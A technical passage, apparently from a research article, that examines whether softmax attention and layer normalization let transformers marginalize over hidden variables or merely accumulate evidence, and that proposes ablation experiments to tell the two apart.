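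The average contains a belief about the cause along one direction. If we scale this belief to be 1 after one + effect and −1 after one − effect, two effects that disagree average to 0, which is correct. But two + effects still average to 1, though the log odds should have doubled. At this stage the belief takes only three values, while the exact log odds in each context take five (0, ±λ and ±2λ) before the cause appears.

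### How a shorter vector doubles the log odds

To get from λ to 2λ, the network must multiply its belief by the number of effects. Adding a term for the number would not work, because the same term would have to raise the log odds when both effects are + and lower them when both are −. The final layer normalization can multiply. Apart from a constant, the log odds of the cause are

log odds = (centred state along the read-out direction) / σ

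where the read-out direction is the one that separates the scores of the two cause tokens, after the learned rescaling, and σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the state. If σ halves and the top stays the same, the log odds double.

The standard deviation falls because of how the network represents the variables. Relative to their mean, the vectors for the cause and the two effects add up to zero. The average of any two is therefore minus half of the third, so if the three vectors are equally long, the average is half as long as each of them. The belief doesn't shrink in the same way, because both effects push it in the same direction.

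Suppose the variable part makes up 90% of σ² after one effect and everything else stays constant. After two effects, the variable part falls from 0.9 to 0.225, and σ² falls from 1 to 0.325. Dividing by the smaller σ multiplies the belief by 1.75. Other parts of the network must supply the remaining factor of 1.14 to reach 2.

Mohammadpour and Franke split the measured increase into these two factors and found that layer normalization accounts for most of it. Most of the reduction in σ² also comes from the variable part, as expected from the geometry.

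The same decomposition explains the errors on held-out examples. After one effect, the log odds were correct even in the held-out context. After two agreeing effects, they fell short of 2λ because σ² decreased by only 67% as much as in the other contexts. In the illustration, this smaller decrease would lower the total factor from 2 to about 1.54. For p = 0.8, the network would give a positive cause a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.94. The researchers traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between the vectors that different parts of the network add to the stream, not to any single part.

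It makes sense that the network generalizes at all, because two agreeing effects give twice the log odds of one at any cue strength. The doubling it learns in two contexts is therefore also correct in the third.

By contrast, the final normalization made little difference in the belief-state experiments of Shai and colleagues. A linear fit to the exact belief had a mean squared error of 0.0004 before normalization and 0.0003 after. So networks don't always need normalization to turn a partial belief into a full one.

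### Can this mechanism count further?

The network's count only distinguishes one effect from two, and it depends on the effects being different variables. Repeated + tokens, as in the cue task, would not reduce σ this way, because averaging identical vectors does not shorten them.

Even with different variables, the geometry gives exactly the right factor only in special cases. Suppose there are V variables in total, with equally long vectors spread out evenly. After k of them, the average is shorter than a single vector by a factor of

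√(k(V − 1)/(V − k))

For three variables and two effects, this factor is exactly 2. If a cause has nine effects and five of them agree, the factor would need to be 5, but the formula gives only 3. Other layers would have to make up the difference.

A different arrangement can count identical tokens. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analyse a single attention layer that averages the counted tokens with one boundary token. The boundary token's share of the average falls as the count grows, so the direction of the average changes. This change survives layer normalization, and the count becomes an angle:

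θ = arctan(ωn)

Here n is the count and ω is the relative size of one token's contribution. With ω = 0.1, going from one token to two turns the vector from 5.7° to 11.3°, but going from 20 to 21 turns it only from 63.4° to 64.5°. A linear read-out that recovers counts up to L after rounding therefore needs larger weights as L grows. Shaffy and colleagues prove that, at fixed width, layer normalization after attention with a learned rescaling reduces the growth of the vector norms required for counting from L to L^(3/4).

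Earlier results on layer normalization were mixed. In the experiments of *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), softmax and layer normalization hindered counting. Layer normalization helped with a related problem in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022). Without it, the paper's hand-built transformers classified strings correctly but became less confident as the strings grew longer, because attention diluted the decisive token. Adding layer normalization with no stabilizing constant in the denominator made the loss independent of length. In that construction, as in Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, dividing by a small σ restores the confidence lost to averaging.

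### What happens when researchers change the belief

Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the network uses the belief direction by adding multiples of one unit of belief to the residual stream just after the useful attention layer. One unit is the amount of belief a single effect produces.

After one effect, adding one unit to the belief should shift the log odds of the cause by λ, and the measured shift was slightly smaller. After two effects, the same addition should shift the log odds more, because layer normalization divides by a smaller σ. The ratio of the two shifts closely matched the ratio of the two values of σ, in both held-out and other contexts. This supports the proposed account of the final step, though the experiment changed the belief and not the normalization itself.

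They also measured the prediction of the other effect. If a network has a belief about the cause, changing it should change both predictions together, according to

P(other effect is +) = p P(cause is +) + (1 − p) P(cause is −)

The measured predictions followed the sum over the hidden cause across the range of added beliefs, most closely when the cues were strongest.

In ordinary data, the belief after one effect is always 1 or −1, so the network could learn the correct answer for each sign without computing the sum. A larger artificial belief can distinguish the sum from such a shortcut. If p = 0.8 and the experimenter adds one unit after a + effect, the probability of a positive cause rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The sum then gives 0.76 for the other effect, whereas a network that merely doubled the log odds of its usual answer, 0.68, would output 0.82. With two added units, the sum gives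 0.79, and tripling the log odds gives 0.91. The correct answer can never exceed 0.8, because even when the cause is certain, an effect matches it only 80% of the time.

Mohammadpour and Franke summarize the network with the shortcut formula, in which both log odds are proportional to the belief. This formula can match the sum exactly at only one positive value of the belief. Their measurements fit the sum well, so either later layers add the curvature the sum requires or the added beliefs were too small to reveal the difference. Reporting both curves with the measured errors at each belief value would settle this.

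### Does layer normalization marginalize here?

The doubling occurs when the network has seen both effects and has to predict the cause. The cause is then the target, so no variable remains to sum out. Attention averages the two pieces of evidence, and layer normalization turns that average into a sum by multiplying it by the number of cues.

The sum over the cause is needed for a different prediction, that of the second effect after the first. Only one effect has appeared by then, so the doubling is not involved. Layer normalization also applies to the output at this position, but a fixed σ would work equally well because each context requires only one size of log odds.

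In the theory of Beck and colleagues, by contrast, marginalization needs the division, and combining evidence takes only addition.

The token identities reveal the cue strength, so it is not a second nuisance variable. In the cue task, where the strength is unknown, the log odds are 1.10 after + but 0.76 after ++−. Multiplying the average by the count gives 1 in both cases, since (1 + 1 − 1)/3 × 3 = 1 for ++−. Exact counting would therefore give the wrong answer, and the network would also have to adjust for disagreement among the cues.

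### Neurons that adjust confidence in language models

Larger language models contain neurons that could make an adjustment of this kind. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied previously discovered "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons write large vectors in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so they hardly change the token scores directly. But they increase σ, so the final normalization shrinks all the scores without changing their order. If the log odds between two tokens are 2, doubling σ reduces them to 1, and the probability of the favoured token falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

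To measure how much of the effect passes through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing σ removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and sometimes most of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing σ made no significant difference. They found similar neurons in other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

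One of these neurons makes GPT-2 Small less confident when text repeats. Capping its activation at its average before the repetition reduced the output entropy by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. This hedging resembles the effect of marginalization, but natural text has no known posterior for checking whether the model hedges by the right amount.

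In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test of the role of normalization. They replaced σ with a constant in GPT-2 models, one normalization layer at a time, and continued training after each replacement. Afterward, the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium had no effect, and the average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The models had become overconfident. Ordinary additional training also weakened these neurons, so the researchers compared the loss with that of a model trained for equally long with normalization intact. On held-out web text, the loss was only 0.025 nats higher without normalization.

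Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that layer normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling is reasonable for average prediction, but the small loss doesn't rule out a role in representing uncertainty. The plug-in answer for +++ adds even less loss, 0.014 bits (0.010 nats), and the overconfidence suggests that normalization did have such a role. The researchers suspect that the lost neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

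Other results since 2024 are more mixed. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. Switching off entropy neurons made the models copy the false statement slightly more often. In Phi-1.5, it switched 0.4% of answers based on learned knowledge to the false statement, compared with 0.2% for switching off random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons lacked the unusually large output vectors that the mechanism of Stolfo and colleagues relies on.

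*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports nearly the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, and concludes that they can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) finds correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 between the length of the hidden state and the entropy of the output. Division by σ would produce a positive correlation, but a correlation can't show that the length causes the uncertainty.

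An entropy neuron could in principle help a transformer average over an unknown cue reliability. It would have to increase σ according to how much the cues disagree. To lower the log odds from 1.10 for + to 0.76 for ++−, σ would have to grow by 44%, which requires the neuron to add a perpendicular vector slightly longer than the rest of the centred state. Layer normalization would then make a correction that marginalization requires. The language-model studies did not test for this, and Mohammadpour and Franke's task does not reward learning it.

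## Which ablations would tell a marginalization mechanism from a correlation?

Removing the division from softmax is a poor test of marginalization, because the network can still give the correct answer even if its attention head marginalizes exactly. In the construction where each position stands for one possible reliability, removing the division changes the outputs for +++ from 0.936 and 0.064 to 0.236 and 0.016. Later layers can still rescale these to the correct answer, because the missing denominator, p(x) = 0.2525, is the same for both signs. They can also correct for a denominator taken from another input. With the denominator for ++−, which is 0.0825, the outputs for +++ become 2.86 and 0.197, and their ratio is still 14.5 to 1.

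The head marginalizes by taking a weighted sum of its value vectors, so a useful test has to change the weights. In a population code, by contrast, removing the divisor changes the computed precision of a sum of two directions from 3 to 48. This error could still go unnoticed in a transformer, because layer normalization turns the activities (3, 12, 18, 12, 3) into the same vector whether or not they are divided by 16.

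The result for softmax also assumes that both signs share one denominator. If one head instead handles the positive sign and another the negative, each with its own softmax over the reliabilities, their denominators are 0.236 and 0.016, the sums that marginalization requires. Dividing by them discards the evidence about the sign, so this network would have to recover the sums elsewhere. An experimenter therefore needs a specific hypothesis about what a head computes before choosing what to edit.

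### Changing the weights of a head

The cue task needs to list the two candidate reliabilities after the cues before a network could learn the exact head. A position can't attend to later ones, so a header at the start can't hold an answer that depends on the cues. If the candidates come after the cues, each candidate's position can hold the answer for that reliability, and a question mark at the end can attend to both.

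Suppose a trained network has an attention head at the question mark. After +++, its weights on the two candidates are close to 0.72 and 0.28, and they follow the posterior of the reliability on other inputs too. This is only a correlation, because the network might compute its answer in a feed-forward layer and make little use of the head.

If the head does the averaging, its output is

w a₁ + (1 − w) a₂

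where w is the weight on the first candidate and a₁ and a₂ are the answers for the two reliabilities. For +++ these answers are 0.999 and 0.771, and for ++− they are 0.9 and 0.6. The formula predicts the result of any change in w.

A temperature edit multiplies every score by β before the softmax, which makes the weights proportional to p(x, n)^β. At β = 0 the weights are equal, which here amounts to fixing them at the prior. As β grows, the head approaches a hard-max, which puts all the weight on the highest score.

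| Edit | Weight on 0.9 after +++ | Answer to +++ | Answer to ++− |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.936 | 0.682 |
| Hard-max | 1 | 0.999 | 0.600 |
| Scores doubled (β = 2) | 0.872 | 0.969 | 0.637 |
| Scores halved (β = ½) | 0.618 | 0.912 | 0.714 |
| Weights fixed at the prior | 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.750 |
| Weights swapped between the two inputs | 0.273 | 0.833 | 0.817 |

Every edit moves the two answers in opposite directions. A hard-max, for example, makes the network more confident after +++, where the higher reliability is more probable, and less confident after ++−, where the lower reliability is more probable. An edit that only made the network more confident in general, such as doubling the final log odds, would raise both answers, to 0.995 and 0.821.

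If the head's weights only correlate with the posterior, the answers should stay at 0.936 and 0.682. The edit might still move them by disturbing something else the head does, but then there would be no reason to expect the values in the table.

The last row is the most useful because its weights come from a real run, so the head still produces its usual kind of average. Swapping weights between +++ and −−− is a good control because these inputs have the same posterior over reliability, so the swap should change nothing.

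These predictions hold only for a head whose positions represent reliabilities. If the positions represent combinations of sign and reliability, a hard-max gives a probability of 1 for both inputs, and doubling the scores raises both answers, to 0.993 and 0.746. The experimenter has to find out what the positions represent before calculating the expected effect of an edit.

### Replacing softmax with another function

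Several alternatives to softmax compute each weight from its own score, without dividing by a sum over positions. Sigmoid attention uses

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

If the scores are log p(x, n), replacing softmax with a sigmoid gives weights of 0.154 and 0.065. Rescaling the output then gives 0.931, which is almost the correct answer. But training with softmax doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the softmax weights. If the trained scores are higher by 5, the sigmoid weights are 0.96 and 0.91, and the answer is 0.888. A marginalizing head could thus give almost any answer between 0.885 and 0.936, depending on a constant that had no effect before the edit. To get a definite prediction, the experimenter has to read the scores from the network.

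The same constant matters for ReLU attention, one of the alternatives that Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, review. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by the number of positions N:

weight = max(0, score) / N

Log probabilities are negative, so both weights would be zero and a head that had marginalized perfectly would have no output.

Linear attention uses each score, divided by N, as the weight. For +++ the two scores are −1.70 and −2.66, so the less probable reliability gets the larger weight in absolute value. After rescaling, the answer is 0.860 for +++ and 0.772 for ++−. These are definite predictions, but the head's raw output consists of negative numbers where later layers normally receive probabilities. If the network gives some other answer, that is weak evidence about what the head did before the ablation.

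If the head only correlates with the posterior, none of the three replacements should change the answer, except through the disturbance that such unusual outputs cause. Researchers usually train a network with the new function from the start or retrain it after the change.

A model without softmax may still divide by pooled activity. SimA, another method Liu and colleagues describe, divides each feature of the queries and keys by the sum of its absolute values across the tokens, then multiplies queries, keys and values together. An experiment testing whether division is necessary would have to remove this division too.

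### Changing the scale in layer normalization

For layer normalization, the quantity to edit is σ, the standard deviation by which the layer divides. There are three simple edits, each followed by the usual learned rescaling:

frozen scale: (h − μ) / σ̄, with σ̄ an average over many inputs

swapped scale: (h − μ) / σ(h′), with h′ the state from another input

removed scale: h − μ

Suppose the final normalization makes the whole correction for unknown reliability in the cue task. The state then has the same component along the read-out direction after + and after ++−, but σ is 1.44 times as large after ++−, which lowers the log odds from 1.10 to 0.76. Swapping the two values of σ would swap the answers, so + would give 0.682 and ++− would give 0.750. Freezing σ halfway between them would give 0.711 for both inputs. Removing σ would also make the two answers equal, at a level that depends on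 the size of the state. With σ frozen or removed, the network would fail the simplest test for marginalization, which is whether it distinguishes + from ++−.

If σ only correlates with disagreement among the cues, the difference between + and ++− is already in the state before normalization. Freezing σ may then make the network more or less confident overall, but it should still answer the two inputs differently.

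Sequence length could confound this comparison, so a better swap keeps the same ten cues, seven + and three −, and changes only the pair of candidate reliabilities. The correct answer is 0.865 when the candidates are 0.9 and 0.6, and 0.972 when they are 0.72 and 0.70. If σ accounts for the whole difference, it must be 1.92 times as large for the first pair, and swapping the σ values should exchange the two answers.

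The common-cause networks of Mohammadpour and Franke would allow a similar test. In their account, the final normalization doubles the log odds after two agreeing effects, mostly through a smaller σ. If other parts of the network contribute a factor of 1.14, as in the earlier illustration, replacing σ with its value from a sequence with one effect should lower the probability of a positive cause from 0.94 to 0.83 at a cue strength of 0.8. Marginalization occurs when the network predicts the second effect from the first, and this prediction should hardly change if σ stays at its usual value for sequences with one effect. Together, these results would confirm that layer normalization accumulates evidence in these networks and does not marginalize. Mohammadpour and Franke measured how σ changes and edited the belief, but they do not report editing σ.

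One can also replace the whole layer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The S-shaped function tanh limits extreme values and applies to each number separately, regardless of the others in the vector. The scalar α and the vectors γ and β are learned. Dividing by the root mean square, a common form of normalization, turns the first number of (1, 1) into 1 and the first number of (1, 7) into 0.2, whereas tanh gives the same result for the first number in both vectors.

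Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because plots of many tokens' inputs and outputs at a normalization layer often form an S-shaped curve. But each token's points lie on a straight line, with a steeper slope when σ is smaller. Dynamic Tanh approximates the curve without giving each token its own slope. If the network uses this slope to correct for unknown reliability, replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh in the trained network should bring the answers for + and ++− close together, at least while αx is small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. If the network makes the correction before the normalization, the two answers should stay apart.

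Other element-wise functions would make useful comparisons. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives one, the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, from layer normalization. It treats outliers more like layer normalization does than Dynamic Tanh does. If a network failed with Dynamic Tanh but recovered with this function, the problem would probably be the handling of extreme values, because neither function pools activity.

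### Editing a trained network and training one without the part

Editing a component of a trained network tests whether that network uses it, while training a network without the component tests whether the task can be learned without it. Baroni and colleagues got opposite results from the two approaches on the same models. When they replaced σ with a constant in all of GPT-2's normalization layers at once, performance collapsed irrecoverably. When they replaced it one layer at a time and trained the model after each replacement, the loss on filtered text rose by only 0.03 to 0.1.

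The first result shows that the rest of the network depended on normalized inputs. The second shows that it could adapt to inputs that weren't normalized, and that adapting changed the model in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. In the model without normalization, it stayed between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues had added a training penalty that encourages similar scales at all positions, but they saw the same change without it, so a network that can't divide by σ can apparently learn to depend less on that division.

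Most recent work that replaces these operations retrains the model. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using either Dynamic Tanh or the usual normalization. The final losses differed by at most 0.01, and the average scores on 15 tasks were the same. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with erf(αx + s), a similar S-shaped function with a learned shift, and reports better results than layer normalization in vision, speech and DNA modelling. The paper attributes the gain mainly to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data.

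Liu and colleagues replaced both operations with small learned networks. For softmax, one network summarizes a row of scores in a single number, and a second uses that number to turn each score into a weight. The weights need not add up to one. They trained image transformers from scratch with each combination on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Normalization | Attention weights | Accuracy |
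|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Softmax | 80.3% |
| Learned replacement | Softmax | 80.2% |
| Layer normalization | Learned replacement | 78.8% |
| Learned replacement | Learned replacement | 80.0% |

Replacing only softmax lowered the score by 1.5 points, about twice the largest reported variation of 0.8 points. The other two combinations came within 0.4 points of the original. Liu and colleagues also found that retraining changed some of the model's other weights considerably, so the new functions do not merely approximate the old ones. Their replacement for layer normalization still multiplies each vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so it could do the same job as σ, which makes Dynamic Tanh the stronger test of whether a network needs a pooled scale.

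These results show that good average performance doesn't require the standard operations, but they don't measure marginalization, because photographs and ordinary text have no known posterior. Zhu and colleagues' loss difference of 0.01 is also about as large as the penalty for giving the plug-in answer to +++. Calibration is somewhat more relevant, and Baroni and colleagues report that the average gap between GPT-2 Medium's confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034 without normalization. They give the original gap as 0.0019, but their confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019.

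Chaudhry and Gadkari trained transformers with some parts frozen at random values. Their task had a nuisance variable, a hidden shift in the two clusters. Accuracy stayed at chance when they froze all four attention matrices, and also when they froze only the queries and keys. Freezing the position vectors did not reduce accuracy. They also compared the intact network with a fixed formula that averages the example labels, weighted by a softmax over the raw similarity between points. The correlation was only about 0.33, so the network does more than this averaging. But the formula cannot subtract the shift, so a network that gave the plug-in answer would also differ from it.

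For the cue task, one compromise between editing and retraining is to edit the network and then train it briefly on the twin task, which reveals the reliability. This lets the later layers adapt to the changed activations without rewarding them for averaging. If the network recovers on the twin task but still gives the predicted wrong answers when the reliability is hidden, the edit probably removed the averaging itself. An unedited network should get the same extra training, to check whether that training alone removes the averaging.

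### Can plain pooling be enough?

A theory from 2026 gives a reason to expect that some networks marginalize without softmax. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, consider examples zᵢ that are independent once a hidden variable θ is known. Each layer computes some function λ of every example and takes the plain average:

φ = (1/N) Σᵢ λ(zᵢ)

No example gets more weight than another through a softmax. A final feed-forward stage then turns the pooled numbers into a prediction, which ideally is

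p(y | x, φ) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x, φ) dθ

Here x is the new input and y is its unknown output. The integral marginalizes over θ, and in this account the feed-forward stage has to compute it.

In the cue task, for example, if λ is 1 for a + cue and −1 for a − cue, the average λ and the number of cues together determine how many cues of each kind there were, and the exact answer depends only on those counts. The average alone is not enough, because it is 1 after both + and +++, where the correct answers are 0.750 and 0.936. A feed-forward layer that receives the average and the number of cues could approximate the correct answer without any head that weighs the reliabilities.

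Raj and Reddy tested the theory on linear regression, where θ is a vector of unknown weights. With a Gaussian prior for θ, a single layer of linear attention with no feed-forward layer did as well as deeper models that pooled the same total number of statistics. In a second version, θ was one of 256 vectors, each defined by a path through a tree with eight levels of branching. Deep models did better in this version because the first pooled statistic indicates which branch to examine next, but they still did worse than a simple step-by-step search that Raj and Reddy simulated.

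The exact posterior over the 256 vectors is a softmax of scores that depend on how well each vector fits the pooled numbers. The network has to approximate the effect of this softmax, but its attention has no softmax.

Raj and Reddy repeated the tree experiment with ordinary linear attention and with softmax attention, and depth helped in both cases. The losses were higher than in the main experiment, but they are hard to compare because these networks trained for 4,000 steps instead of 40,000. Comparing the two types of attention also does not isolate the effect of softmax, because each softmax head can retrieve a different summary for every new input, while a linear head computes one summary for all of them.

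Raj and Reddy conclude only that pooling "may be sufficient" when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Their trained networks also keep layer normalization, so they still use division even without softmax. They minimize squared error, which trains them to predict the posterior mean rather than the whole predictive distribution. In Kang and colleagues' regression experiments, attention without division had much higher errors at unfamiliar context lengths, which is a reason not to extend Raj and Reddy's result too far.

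The table compares the predictions with these papers' experiments on tasks that have a hidden variable to average over. A dash means that the test appears in none of these papers, though other researchers may have run it.

| Edit | If the part marginalizes | If it only correlates | Tests with a variable to average over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or swap the softmax denominator | No change after rescaling | No change | – |
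| Hard-max, temperature, fixed or swapped weights | +++ and ++− move in opposite directions, by computed amounts | No change, or general damage | – |
| Sigmoid, ReLU or linear weights in a trained network | Answers follow from the measured scores | No change, or general damage | – |
| Freeze or remove σ | + and ++− get the same answer | The difference remains | – |
| Swap σ | The two answers change places | No exchange | –; Mohammadpour and Franke edited the belief, not σ |
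| Dynamic Tanh in a trained network | + and ++− get similar answers | The difference remains | – |
| Train with linear attention | Other layers may take over | Little change | Raj and Reddy: depth helps with linear and softmax attention |
| Train with random, frozen queries and keys | Failure, or other layers take over | Little change if training succeeds | Chaudhry and Gadkari: accuracy at chance |

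### How an ablation can mislead

General damage can imitate the loss of marginalization. Suppose an edit shrinks all the network's log odds by 24%. The answer to +++ then falls from 0.936 to 0.885, the same value it would have if the head had started to use the prior weights. The answer to ++− distinguishes the two explanations, because the damage lowers it to 0.641 while the prior weights raise it to 0.750.

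An edit can also produce activations that later layers never saw in training. A constant σ̄ that suits most tokens in GPT-2 Medium would leave the unusually long vector at the first token several times too large. Baroni and colleagues found that rare inputs can fail badly even after retraining. On one collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were almost the same (1.09 and 1.01), and a very small number of samples caused the difference in the averages. An experimenter who looked only at the average would think that the model had lost its abilities altogether.

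An edit can also have no effect because a later normalization cancels it. Suppose a head's output shrinks to a quarter of its size, as it does in the exact construction after +++ when the denominator is missing. If that output supplies 99% of the variance in the residual stream and is perpendicular to the rest, the next layer normalization restores it to 93% of its original strength. If it supplies half the variance, it returns to only 34%. The experimenter can check for this by repeating the edit with every later σ held at its value from the unedited run.

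The same step is useful when removing a whole head, because removal changes σ and therefore rescales everything else in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's score with an estimate that keeps σ fixed. The estimate was off by an average of 49% of the effect's size. Much of a head's apparent contribution can therefore come from the change in scale.

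Removing one head may change little even if the network normally relies on it. Another head might compute the same average, or a feed-forward layer might recompute it from the cues when the head's output is missing. Swapping the head's weights is less likely to trigger such a backup because the head still produces a plausible output. If two heads contribute equally, swapping the weights in one should produce about half the predicted shift, and swapping them in both should produce all of it.

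Results from training a network without one of its parts can also be hard to interpret, because training sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. When Chaudhry and Gadkari made 10% of the example labels wrong, average accuracy over three runs was 70.2%, with a margin of error of 11.6 points, compared with a margin of 0.3 points for the ordinary network. One failed run without softmax would therefore be poor evidence that the task requires softmax.

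### What would count as strong evidence?

One condition of the strongest test is that the edit must shift the answers by the amount the proposed mechanism predicts. The experimenter should calculate the shifts beforehand for many headers and cue counts, then plot the measured shifts against them. A slope near 1 supports the mechanism, while a slope near 0 means that the network doesn't use the edited part in this way. The calculation should use the network's own answers for known reliabilities. If the network answers 0.99 and 0.78 for +++ under the two reliabilities, swapping in the weights for ++− should give 0.837, not the 0.833 that ideal answers would give.

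The closest published example of such a graded test is Raj and Reddy's experiment with the tree. They recorded the keys a deep network used for examples from one hidden vector, then inserted them from a chosen layer onward while the network processed examples from another. The error was large when the two vectors' paths separated near the root and the replacement began early. It disappeared when the vectors were close together or the replacement began late. As a control, they took the keys from different examples of the same vector. This is good evidence that early results determine which statistics the network collects next, but it does not show where the network averages over the vectors that remain possible.

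The second condition is that the edit must spare the twin task. If both candidate positions list a reliability of 0.9, they hold the same answer a, and any weights that add up to one give

w a + (1 − w) a = a

Applying a hard-max, changing the temperature or swapping the weights should therefore leave the twin task's answer to +++ at 0.999. If an edit also harms the twin task, it has damaged the reading of the cues or some later step. Swapping σ between + and ++− should also leave the twin task unchanged, because the two inputs have the same log odds once the reliability is known.

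The third condition is that restoring one quantity must reverse the effect. This is informative only if the intervention changed more than that quantity, since otherwise restoring it brings back the original network. For example, the experimenter can replace the head's query after +++ with the query from ++−, which changes all of the head's scores, and then restore only the two original weights on the candidates. The answer should return from 0.833 to 0.936. For layer normalization, the experimenter can freeze σ in every layer and then restore the correct value in the final one. If + and ++− regain their different answers, the final σ is enough to produce the correction.

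A network that averages in a feed-forward layer would fail these tests at every attention head and still marginalize perfectly. The experimenter can apply the same reasoning to the network's probability for the higher reliability, if they can find where the residual stream encodes it. Changing that probability from 0.723 to 0.273 before the feed-forward layer should move the answer to +++ from 0.936 to 0.833, and should have no effect when the two candidate reliabilities are the same.
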